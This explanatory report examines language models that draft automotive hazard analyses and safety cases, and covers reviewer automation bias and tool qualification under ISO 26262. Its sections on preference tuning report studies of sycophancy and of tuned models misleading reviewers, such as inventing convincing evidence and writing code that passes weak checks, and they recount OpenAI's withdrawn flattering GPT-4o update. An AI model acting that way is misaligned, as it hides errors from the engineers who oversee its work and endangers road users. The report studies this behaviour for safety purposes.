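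The researchers then applied STPA to the tool itself. This revealed hazards that an analysis of a braking system would not normally include. For example, someone could change the model's instructions between two runs, email a report that still contains known errors, or tamper with the system description and so steer the analysis. The researchers used such hazards to derive eight rules for running the tool, such as recording the model version and blocking the export of a report with unresolved errors. Another 21 rules cover how the model writes. For example, it must cite only real standards and give every safety constraint a testable condition.

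Researchers tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe answers, such as invented standards or overconfident conclusions. They collected 300 answers under five sets of instructions and scored each from 0 to 2. The 21 writing rules raised the mean score from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80%. Answers given under general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 1.05, almost the same as with no instructions. The eight rules for running the tool made no measurable difference. The researchers expected this because those rules cover matters such as record-keeping, which a single answer does not involve.

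The score rises a lot, but it partly measures whether the model follows its instructions. A model told not to invent standards will do better on a request likely to elicit an invented one. The researchers also wrote the scoring guide themselves and made no comparison with practising engineers. The experiment therefore shows that specific instructions make drafts more disciplined, but not that the drafts contain more of the real hazards.

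The researchers could not reproduce an early result in which stronger instructions seemed to help the tool identify more of the eight operating rules when it analysed itself. When they repeated the test with fixed settings, the tool found six of the rules with no instructions and three with the full set of instructions, and further runs suggested that most of this difference was random. A company that evaluates a drafting tool should therefore run it several times before drawing conclusions.

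The choice of model made a clearer difference. With the full instructions, two versions of GPT-4o together found three of the eight rules, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together found all eight. This suggests that newer models might also do better on SAFARI.

### Drafting safety arguments

There is less evidence on how well language models draft safety arguments than on how well they draft hazard analyses. Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed the field for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works, eight of which tested how well the models performed, and concluded that none of the studies had shown that using the models this way works.

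Some studies tested a model's knowledge of the notation used for safety arguments, but the answers are in manuals available online. Others checked whether a model could reproduce an argument that people had written. Those arguments were small academic examples published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating them from memory. Studies that compared several models could show which was best, but not whether it was good enough.

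More recent work has used realistic documents. Seldon's *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (2025) compares model-written hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with those of experienced engineers. It recommends using the models to help with documentation and traceability rather than to replace experts.

In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues gave a model access to the technical files of a wildfire monitoring system. The model wrote 70 assurance cases about compliance with the EU's cybersecurity rules. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 referred to a company document and 49 did not.

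A program can instantly find the 49 missing references. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat them as useful signs of gaps in the company's documentation, but a reference may also be missing because the model overlooked a document or made up the evidence. The other 307 pieces of evidence still need checking, because a reference does not show that the document supports the claim. The researchers acknowledge that their measure covers traceability, not correctness.

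### Criticising safety arguments

A language model can also look for defeaters, the reasons why a claim in a safety case may be false. Graydon and Lehman describe a test on 58 statements from a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had identified. Graydon and Lehman question whether this is the right comparison, since a checklist of common defeaters might help engineers just as much as the model.

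Experts do not agree on which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of 171 model-written defeaters for an adaptive cruise control system and the collider. The experts had separately rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

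κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the experts gave the same rating in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly negative, at −0.024. The highest kappa for any part was 0.442.

Rohlinger and colleagues propose an automatic rating system trained on defeaters whose ratings the experts agreed on. It would be more consistent than two people, but its ratings could still be wrong. Its training also left out the disputed cases, where reviewers need the most help.

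In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review complete assurance cases. One of the researchers rated the 960 resulting reviews for usefulness and accuracy. Many were informative when the prompt explained the task step by step. In a safety case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" as having no evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same criticism of a second claim that did have evidence, apparently because both claims had the same label.

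The four models barely agreed on the quality of the assurance cases, with values from −0.16 to 0.15 on a version of kappa for several raters. A second model's approval is therefore weak evidence that a draft is sound. Yu and colleagues, who used models from 2024 and early 2025, conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

### What a draft does to its reviewer

Most proposals rely on engineers to catch the model's errors, but a draft may change what the engineers notice. Siddique argues that reviewers who start from a model's hazard list tend to think within its categories, spend their time checking its entries and doubt hazards that it leaves out. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes. Siddique expresses the result as a formula:

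Q = A + (1 − A) × r × H

Q is the share of hazards that the final analysis contains, A is the share that the model finds, H is the share that an engineer would find alone, and r is the fraction of that ability the engineer retains after seeing the model's draft. In Siddique's example, A is 0.65 and H is 0.85. The four effects reduce r to about 0.10 (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6), which gives Q = 0.68, lower than the 0.85 the engineer would have achieved without the model.

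Siddique's numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the formula still gives a break-even point. With the same A and H, starting from a draft improves the analysis only if r is above about 0.67, meaning that reviewers keep more than about two-thirds of their normal ability to find what the model missed.

In another arrangement, the engineer finishes an analysis first and the model then looks for gaps. With similar assumptions, Siddique calculates that this would find 90% of the hazards. Under the formula, this arrangement can't find fewer hazards than the engineer would alone, because the model can only add to the engineer's list. In practice, a long list of poor suggestions would take up time that the engineer could have spent on the original analysis.

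Trials in other professions suggest the concern is reasonable. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a study of experts who analyse software without its source code. When a language model confidently reported a security flaw that did not exist, the experts often investigated it, sometimes spending much longer on that part of the program than they would have without AI.

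EURECOM compares this with a trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced software developers were 19% slower when they could use AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence of how current tools affect developers' speed. Plausible but wrong output may remain hard to catch even with better models, because reviewers can become less alert when errors are rarer.

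The effect of model-written drafts on safety engineers' time and missed errors remains largely unmeasured. Graydon and Lehman call for experiments on how well people supervise a model's drafts. Siddique proposes controlled studies that would record how engineers divide their time, which hazards they keep and how many they find on their own.

### The case for using language models

The first argument for drafting with a language model is that experts are scarce. *Unlocking Automotive Safety*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, presents the institute's tool LASAR. The tool sorts a catalogue of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, then proposes ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, with reasons and examples. Engineers review the proposals, and the tool enters the results in the HARA table.

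A language model can work through hundreds of combinations of road, weather and traffic that tired workshop participants might skip. Its speed also helps when software changes every few months. Yu and colleagues note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of a document that long may check its presentation more than its argument, so even an imperfect assistant could help.

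The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the argument for them. Fraunhofer IESE reports that LASAR's detailed reasons made engineers more confident in the HARA's quality, but gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. Added confidence helps only if the analysis is better, and a sycophantic model could raise confidence without improving the analysis. According to Siddique, some vendors and consultants claim that AI can reduce certification effort by 60–80%. Graydon and Lehman doubt that savings can be large, because thinking through a safety argument is harder than typing it.

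The consistency of a model's output depends on how a company sets up the tool. Fraunhofer IKS finds that simple requests such as "list hazards" often produce inconsistently structured results that are hard to trace and review. It gives the model a restricted role in a workflow that engineers lead, with fixed checkpoints. In Tetteh and colleagues' repeated runs, the number of unsafe control actions the model listed varied by about 18% without instructions and 2.4% with the full set of instructions.

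Refusing to use a model also has risks, because the model might have suggested a hazard that the workshop overlooked. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn against unwarranted rejection as well as over-reliance.

### Which errors are cheap to find

The benefits and risks of using language models vary so much between tasks that a general verdict is of little use to a company. It is more useful to judge each task by how much work it takes to find an error in the draft.

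| Drafting task | How engineers can find an error | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving the ASIL from the three ratings | Compare with the standard's table | Almost nothing, and a simple program can do the whole task |
| Filling in templates and linking items | Run a program that finds empty fields and broken links | Low |
| Rewriting an approved requirement | Compare the two versions | Low |
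| Describing the order of events in a program | Apply fixed rules and compare the description with the code | Low to medium |
| Citing evidence for a claim | Run a program to find missing references, then read the documents | Medium |
| Rating severity, exposure and controllability | Repeat the expert judgement | High |
| Listing all hazardous events or defeaters | Do a separate analysis, which may also miss some | Very high |

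Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, describe a check that takes fairly little effort. They use emergency braking software with deliberate faults. In one version the car accelerates after detecting a pedestrian, and in another it brakes before detecting anyone. A language model turns the code into a sequence of events, and an ordinary program checks the sequence against rules such as "the car must not accelerate after detecting a pedestrian". The program may approve faulty code if the model gets the sequence wrong, for example by putting two events in the wrong order.

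Engineers can also run software to see whether it fails, which they cannot do with a HARA. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) ran automated checks on code that six models wrote for four safety-related tasks, and listed the most frequent faults for human reviewers.

Engineers can reduce the work of checking a model's output by writing the first list of hazardous events themselves and then asking the model for additions. They then only have to judge each suggestion, and anything the model misses leaves their original analysis no worse. If the model writes the first list, they have to search for everything it left out. The same applies to ratings. An engineer who has already chosen C3 can treat a model's C1 as a reason to look again, as long as the model's answer does not replace the engineer's own.

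## How does preference tuning affect a model that writes for reviewers?

A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers, written by people or by other models. Preference tuning comes last and trains the model to produce answers that raters prefer. Raters do much the same job as the engineers who review a safety document, since both read what the model wrote and decide whether to approve it. Tuning can therefore change how easily reviewers find the errors in a draft, as well as how many errors it contains.

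### From comparisons to a tuned model

Suppose an engineer has rated the controllability of unwanted braking on a motorway as C1 and asks a model whether that is right. In answer A, the model agrees and gives a fluent reason. In answer B, it objects that the driver behind has about a second to react, and recommends C3. The model's developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 69 of them prefer A, although B is better.

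The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score called its reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is 0.8 higher, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.45), or 69%, so a reward model that scores A 0.8 higher than B matches raters who prefer A 69% of the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 fit as well as 5.2 and 4.4.

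Next, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with higher rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. The table applies the formula to a model that gives only answers A and B.

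| Chance of answer A before tuning | After weak tuning (β = 1) | After strong tuning (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 88% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% |

When 69% of raters favor agreement, strong tuning produces a model that agrees with the engineer 88% of the time. The effect is much smaller if the model almost never agreed before tuning. Shapira and colleagues likewise find that tuning changes little where the model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes.

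Developers can also use the reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Direct methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model. They rearrange the formula above so that the change in each answer's probability replaces its reward, and then train the language model on the raters' choices, so the raters' mistakes still affect the model.

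### Approval and correctness

ISO 26262 relies on reviewers to find errors in safety documents. Preference tuning trains a model to produce answers that raters approve. Approval can rise because more answers are right or because raters miss more of the wrong ones. The developer sees only the raters' choices, so it cannot tell which has happened. Preference tuning may therefore improve the average draft while making the remaining errors harder for reviewers to find.

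Preference tuning can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or please its reader even when this makes it less accurate. A sycophantic model needs some hint of what the reader thinks, such as "we consider this event QM" in the prompt. A model can also become more persuasive without any such hint, for example by giving a tidy justification for a wrong severity rating. Removing the hint from the prompt would help against sycophancy but not against persuasive errors.

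### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence of sycophancy from tests of five assistants of that time. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

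To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They calculated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

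Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher in 45% of cases. The false answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. A bare "C1 is wrong" may similarly lose to a well-written defence of C1, even if "C1 is wrong, because the driver behind cannot react in time" would win.

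More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and depends on the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of human choices, including one that Sharma and colleagues had used. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Difference |
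|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, asked to pick the more helpful answer as if the request were their own | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website, voting on answers to their own prompts | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid or recruited annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

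In the remaining pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

A weak preference can have a large effect if training amplifies it. For each of a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling then made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. Tuning can reduce sycophancy where corrections score higher, which may explain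 why Sharma and colleagues found that tuning increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

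The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's account does not establish how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because it is the company's own early assessment and several changes came at once. But it shows that user approval can hide the problem even from a developer that is looking for problems. A carmaker could make the same mistake if it judged a drafting tool by how much its engineers liked the drafts.

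### Do errors become harder to find?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested persuasion directly. They tuned small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then had people judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after tuning, while correctness barely improved. Reviewers approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before tuning and 47.9% afterwards. Approval of wrong answers to questions rose by 24.1 points in one of two set-ups.

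The tuned model's programs were harder to read, and they often passed the few simple tests that reviewers wrote but failed more thorough ones. In the question task, the tuned model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The reward model was never given the text each question was about, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. The language model was given such a short extract that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they corrected these problems in one set-up and used a newer model, tuning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where they found milder flaws.

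The critique shows that the effect sizes in Wen and colleagues' study are unreliable. Chandna and colleagues accept the general concern, but their rerun suggests that tuning mostly teaches a model to be right if the model and its raters have the information they need. That condition could easily fail for safety documents. A rater who compares two hazard analyses without the item definition, or without knowing how emergency braking works, is much like a reward model that wasn't given the text.

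*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar mix of benefit and harm. After tuning, more than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the tuned model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. A safety case could contain the same faults, as in "the risk of a missed pedestrian has been adequately addressed".

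### Reducing sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that would stop tuning from making a model more sycophantic. The correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief. In the C1 rating example, a penalty of 0.8 would cancel the difference in reward and leave the chance of answer A at 40%. To apply the penalty, the developer has to know that the user is wrong. That is easy to tell for a trivia question with a published answer, but for a controllability rating it takes the same expert judgement that the review is supposed to provide.

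Another approach is to train the model on better examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy. For sycophancy, the agents worked on a small open model called Qwen3.5-2B. In 98% of their methods, the model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

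Share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

In two full runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score, averaged over several tests. If a model's answers stayed truthful in 60% of cases, closing a quarter of the gap would raise this to 70%. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on a larger model. A more novel method did at least as well on the main tests but worse in simulated conversations, so a better benchmark score may not carry over to other kinds of use.

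Chen and colleagues' agents also used preference tuning to reduce other failures, such as seeking power and hiding uncertainty. Whether preference tuning helps or harms therefore depends on which answers the developer marks as preferred.

### From general tasks to safety documents

These experiments used trivia, moral claims, poems, programming exercises and questions about stories, not hazard analyses or safety cases. They show that the effect exists on general tasks, but not how large it is in a HARA. The SAFARI results do not measure this either. Wu and colleagues did not compare tuned models with untuned versions of the same models, so the wrong ratings may have had nothing to do with tuning.

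The effect would be smaller in a carmaker's review to the extent that safety engineers have more than three minutes, know the subject and are accountable for the result. But some errors would also be harder to notice, which would increase the effect. A wrong program may crash when someone runs it, whereas a wrong exposure rating in a table causes no such visible failure.

A carmaker could measure sycophancy on its own past projects. It would give the model 300 events with agreed ratings, first without comment and then with the remark "our team considers this QM". If the model wrongly chose QM for 15% of the events without the remark and 25% with it, the remark would account for the additional 10 percentage points. To find out how much of that effect comes from preference tuning, the carmaker would also need the model's untuned version, which only some developers release. To test whether the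 model's drafts are too persuasive, it would need engineers to review documents with planted errors.

Information about the user can also act as a hint. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching user profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A drafting tool that remembers each engineer's role and opinions could have the same effect, so the 300-event test should be run with the tool's memory switched on, as it will be when engineers use it.

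### Errors left after review

The number of errors that remain after review depends on the model and the reviewer together:

Errors left = documents × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The calculation below counts ratings rather than whole documents. Suppose a company uses a model to rate 400 hazardous events that all need an ASIL. In SAFARI, models marked 14.9% of such events QM, or 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning first. At those rates, the model would make about 60 errors before review, or 164 if it wrote out its reasoning first. The catch rates in the table (the share of errors that reviewers find) are assumptions, because SAFARI did not measure them.

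| Assumed catch rate | Errors left at a 14.9% error rate | Errors left at a 41.0% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 16 |
| 80% | 12 | 33 |
| 60% | 24 | 66 |
| 35% | 39 | 107 |

Each remaining error is a hazardous event without a safety goal. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, twice as many errors remain. To make up for this, tuning would have to halve the error rate, from 14.9% to about 7.5%. If tuning reduced the error rate only to 10%, the drafts would be visibly better, but 16 errors would remain instead of 12.

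Adding a second reviewer helps if the two tend to miss different errors. If two reviewers each catch 80% of the errors independently, about 2 of the 60 would remain. If the same persuasive wording misled both, the number would be closer to 12.

A model that checks an engineer's work adds little if it misses the same hazards as the engineer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI system finds 60%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same hazard only 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4), so even a mediocre model is useful. But a sycophantic model that endorsed the engineer's list would miss whatever the engineer missed, and 20% of hazards would still go unnoticed.

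### Automation bias in expert reviewers

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Accepting a model's incorrect C1 would be an error of commission, while failing to notice that the draft leaves out a hazardous event would be an error of omission.

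The best measurements come from medicine, where experts also make judgements that are hard to check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

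Training people about AI does not remove the effect either. In the 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. Because only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average difference of 11.6 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult the recommendations.

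In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), accuracy among 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they could see a model's answer and its sources. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong decisions and to change 23 correct decisions to wrong ones.

The sources had opposite effects depending on whether the model was right. When physicians had first answered correctly and the model then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, but they matter for safety cases, where a reference to a real test report could make a reviewer less likely to reject a claim that the report does not support.

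These results suggest that the assumed catch rates of 60% and 35% are plausible, although the results do not come from HARA reviews. The assumed rates may even be too high, because Chanda and colleagues' figures cover only cases in which the physician had already found the right answer.

Other evidence points to smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was correct, so this figure can't be converted directly into the rate at which experts catch wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used crowdworkers with little reason to care about the result, and the evidence was much weaker when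 experts did their own kind of work. Safety engineers have reasons to care, so the crowdworker results probably overstate how biased engineers would be.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. A HARA tool that lets an engineer accept a rating with one click but requires a written reason to change it makes accepting the rating easier than correcting it. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that difference.

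Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that they can increase over-reliance, and reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task. Checking a controllability rating takes almost as much thought as choosing one. The same summary says that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the model. An engineer should therefore record both the rating and the reasons for it, so that anyone who later changes the rating has to address those reasons.

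### Who rated the answers?

If raters' judgements shape the drafts, a carmaker has reason to ask where those judgements came from, as it would for the labels on pedestrian images. The raters for the three public datasets were crowdworkers, website users and annotators from five countries, and none of the projects set out to recruit safety engineers. Raters without that background can judge whether a hazard analysis is clear and looks complete, but not whether a controllability rating of C1 is correct.

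A carmaker could put these questions to a model's provider:

- Who compared the answers, and did anyone with engineering experience rate the technical ones?
- What did the instructions say about an answer that is polite and wrong?
- Could raters see the source documents and check facts, and how long did they have?
- Did the same people write the prompts and choose between the answers?
- Which judgements came from another AI model, and what criteria did it apply?

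The last question matters because developers also use models as raters. Claude 2's reward model combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose criteria either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not that it is typical.

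Agreement among a provider's raters is limited evidence of quality. Raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which checks for agreement would not remove (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). For instance, if all the raters are in a hurry, they may all prefer the answer that is easiest to approve.

Errors can also come from the text used in the model's first stage of training, before preference tuning. ISO sells its standards, so a model may have learned about ISO 26262 mainly from articles, slides and forum posts. Many of these describe the 2011 edition, so the model could repeat a recommendation that the 2018 edition dropped. A carmaker can reduce this risk by giving the model the current text, if its licence allows that, but it can't improve the ratings used in preference tuning.

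The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used for training. They must also tell companies that build a model into their own AI systems the type and provenance of the training data. A carmaker that develops its own drafting tool could use this second duty to ask about preference data, but one that subscribes to a finished assistant may have to rely on its contract. Both duties concern data, so a carmaker would do best to ask explicitly for the raters' qualifications and instructions.

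A carmaker could instead tune a model on its own engineers' choices. It would then know who the raters were and how competent they were. But engineers who rate replies to their own prompts may reward the model for sharing their misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce more sycophantic models than independent rating, though they have not tested it. The company could have engineers from another project rate the replies, without telling them which answer the prompt's writer had hoped for.

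## Could a preference-tuned model be accepted under these standards today?

In June 2026, Di Miscio and Saracino, two engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, presented a language-model tool that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles (*Applying AI to safety-critical product development*). They expect it to be rated TCL1, the tool confidence level that needs no qualification, under ISO 26262's rules on confidence in software tools (Part 8, Clause 11). They base this on a tool impact rating of TI2, because the tool can mask an error in the requirements, and an error detection rating of TD1, because they have high confidence that the workflow would prevent or catch its mistakes. An independent reviewer could still reject the TCL1 rating.

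### What the NVIDIA rating depends on

The tool checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down. Only one of its eight phases, the analysis itself, relies mainly on the language model. Five are conventional steps such as fetching the requirements and storing the results, and two mix conventional and AI methods. NVIDIA can therefore test much of the tool like ordinary software.

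The engineers also bar the tool from editing requirements and don't let anyone use its findings as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. They tune it to favor false alarms over missed errors, because a false alarm usually takes only a second look to dismiss, while a missed error may reach the car.

At TCL1, Clause 11 does not require NVIDIA to prove how many faulty requirements the tool misses, so human review and later checks have to find them. But Di Miscio and Saracino also list automation bias and complacency among the risks of AI reviewers, and both weaken human review. Later checks are a poor fallback too, because the engineers consider late discovery a danger in every phase of development.

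### The case for and against TD1

*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the output within an approved process. This supports TD1. If NVIDIA's engineers review requirements as thoroughly as they did without the tool, they are no worse off when it misses a problem, and they benefit when it correctly flags one.

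That condition conflicts with the reason for having the tool. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that thousands of documents produce tens of millions of pairs to compare, which would take people tens of thousands of working days, so nobody will repeat the tool's comparisons. A correct alarm about two contradictory requirements still helps, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that two requirements are consistent, because no person has compared them.

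Validas, a company that qualifies software tools, often rates tools that train a network at TCL1 but typically rates tools that verify the network at TCL3, because an error in a verification tool can hide a real defect. A tool that reviews requirements can hide defects in the same way. *AI in Safety-Critical Engineering*, a guide from the engineering consultancy LHP, recommends that companies determine the rating for each use of AI rather than assume TCL1.

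Siddique's formula for hazard lists also applies here. Suppose a specification contains 100 faulty requirements, of which engineers alone would find 80 and the tool flags 70. If the engineers confirm all 70 and find a share *h* of the 30 the tool missed, the total found is 70 + 30*h*.

| Share of the tool's misses that engineers find | Faulty requirements found |
|---|---|
| 80%, as they would without the tool | 94 |
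| 33% | 80 |
| 10% | 73 |

The same tool with the same rating could therefore improve the review or make it worse. TD1 is convincing only if the company has measured what its engineers still find when they use the tool. A description of the workflow does not show what they find. Clause 11 also sets no figure for "high confidence".

### Classifying a model that drafts the HARA

A carmaker might also have a preference-tuned model draft the HARA for the pedestrian detector's braking function. Di Miscio and Saracino would postpone this, because they want AI review to become "boringly reliable" before AI writes requirements or similar documents.

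The drafting model is clearly TI2, because its mistakes can remove a safety goal. Later tests would probably not reveal these mistakes, so catching them would depend on the people who edit the draft. Unless the carmaker has measured how many they catch, it should choose TD3, which makes the model TCL3.

Thomas and Wagner classify uses of language models by the model's autonomy, the impact of the use and how observable the resulting document is. Under this scheme, drafting a HARA is a high-impact use, and a reviewer cannot observe a hazardous event that the model left out.

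Clause 11 also becomes circular here, because the recommended qualification methods depend on the highest ASIL involved, and the HARA determines the ASIL. The carmaker has to assume ASIL D until the HARA is finished. According to *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook from the engineering software maker Ansys, a company with a TCL3 tool must then choose one of the two highly recommended methods, validation or development to a safety standard.

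### Trying the four qualification methods

Confidence from use requires a record of the same tool doing the same job, and language models change too often for such a record to build up. LHP points out that a prompt template qualified with one version of a model is not automatically qualified with the next. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the carmaker completes two HARAs in that time, each with 40 events that need an ASIL, even a perfect record would cover only 80 events per version. By the 3/n rule, the model could still wrongly mark nearly 4% of such events QM.

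The record would also be unreliable, because a carmaker that has found no errors in two years of use may not have looked for them. An error by a compiler often makes the program fail, but a hazardous event missing from a HARA may stay hidden until an accident.

Evaluating the development process would mean auditing the model's supplier, including its raters and their instructions. Suppliers rarely disclose these details in full. A carmaker that does the preference tuning itself still depends on another company for the original training.

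Even with full access, the auditor would have no agreed criteria for judging preference tuning, because no automotive standard describes a good process for it. The auditor also could not rely on the developer's usual tests, because the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed them.

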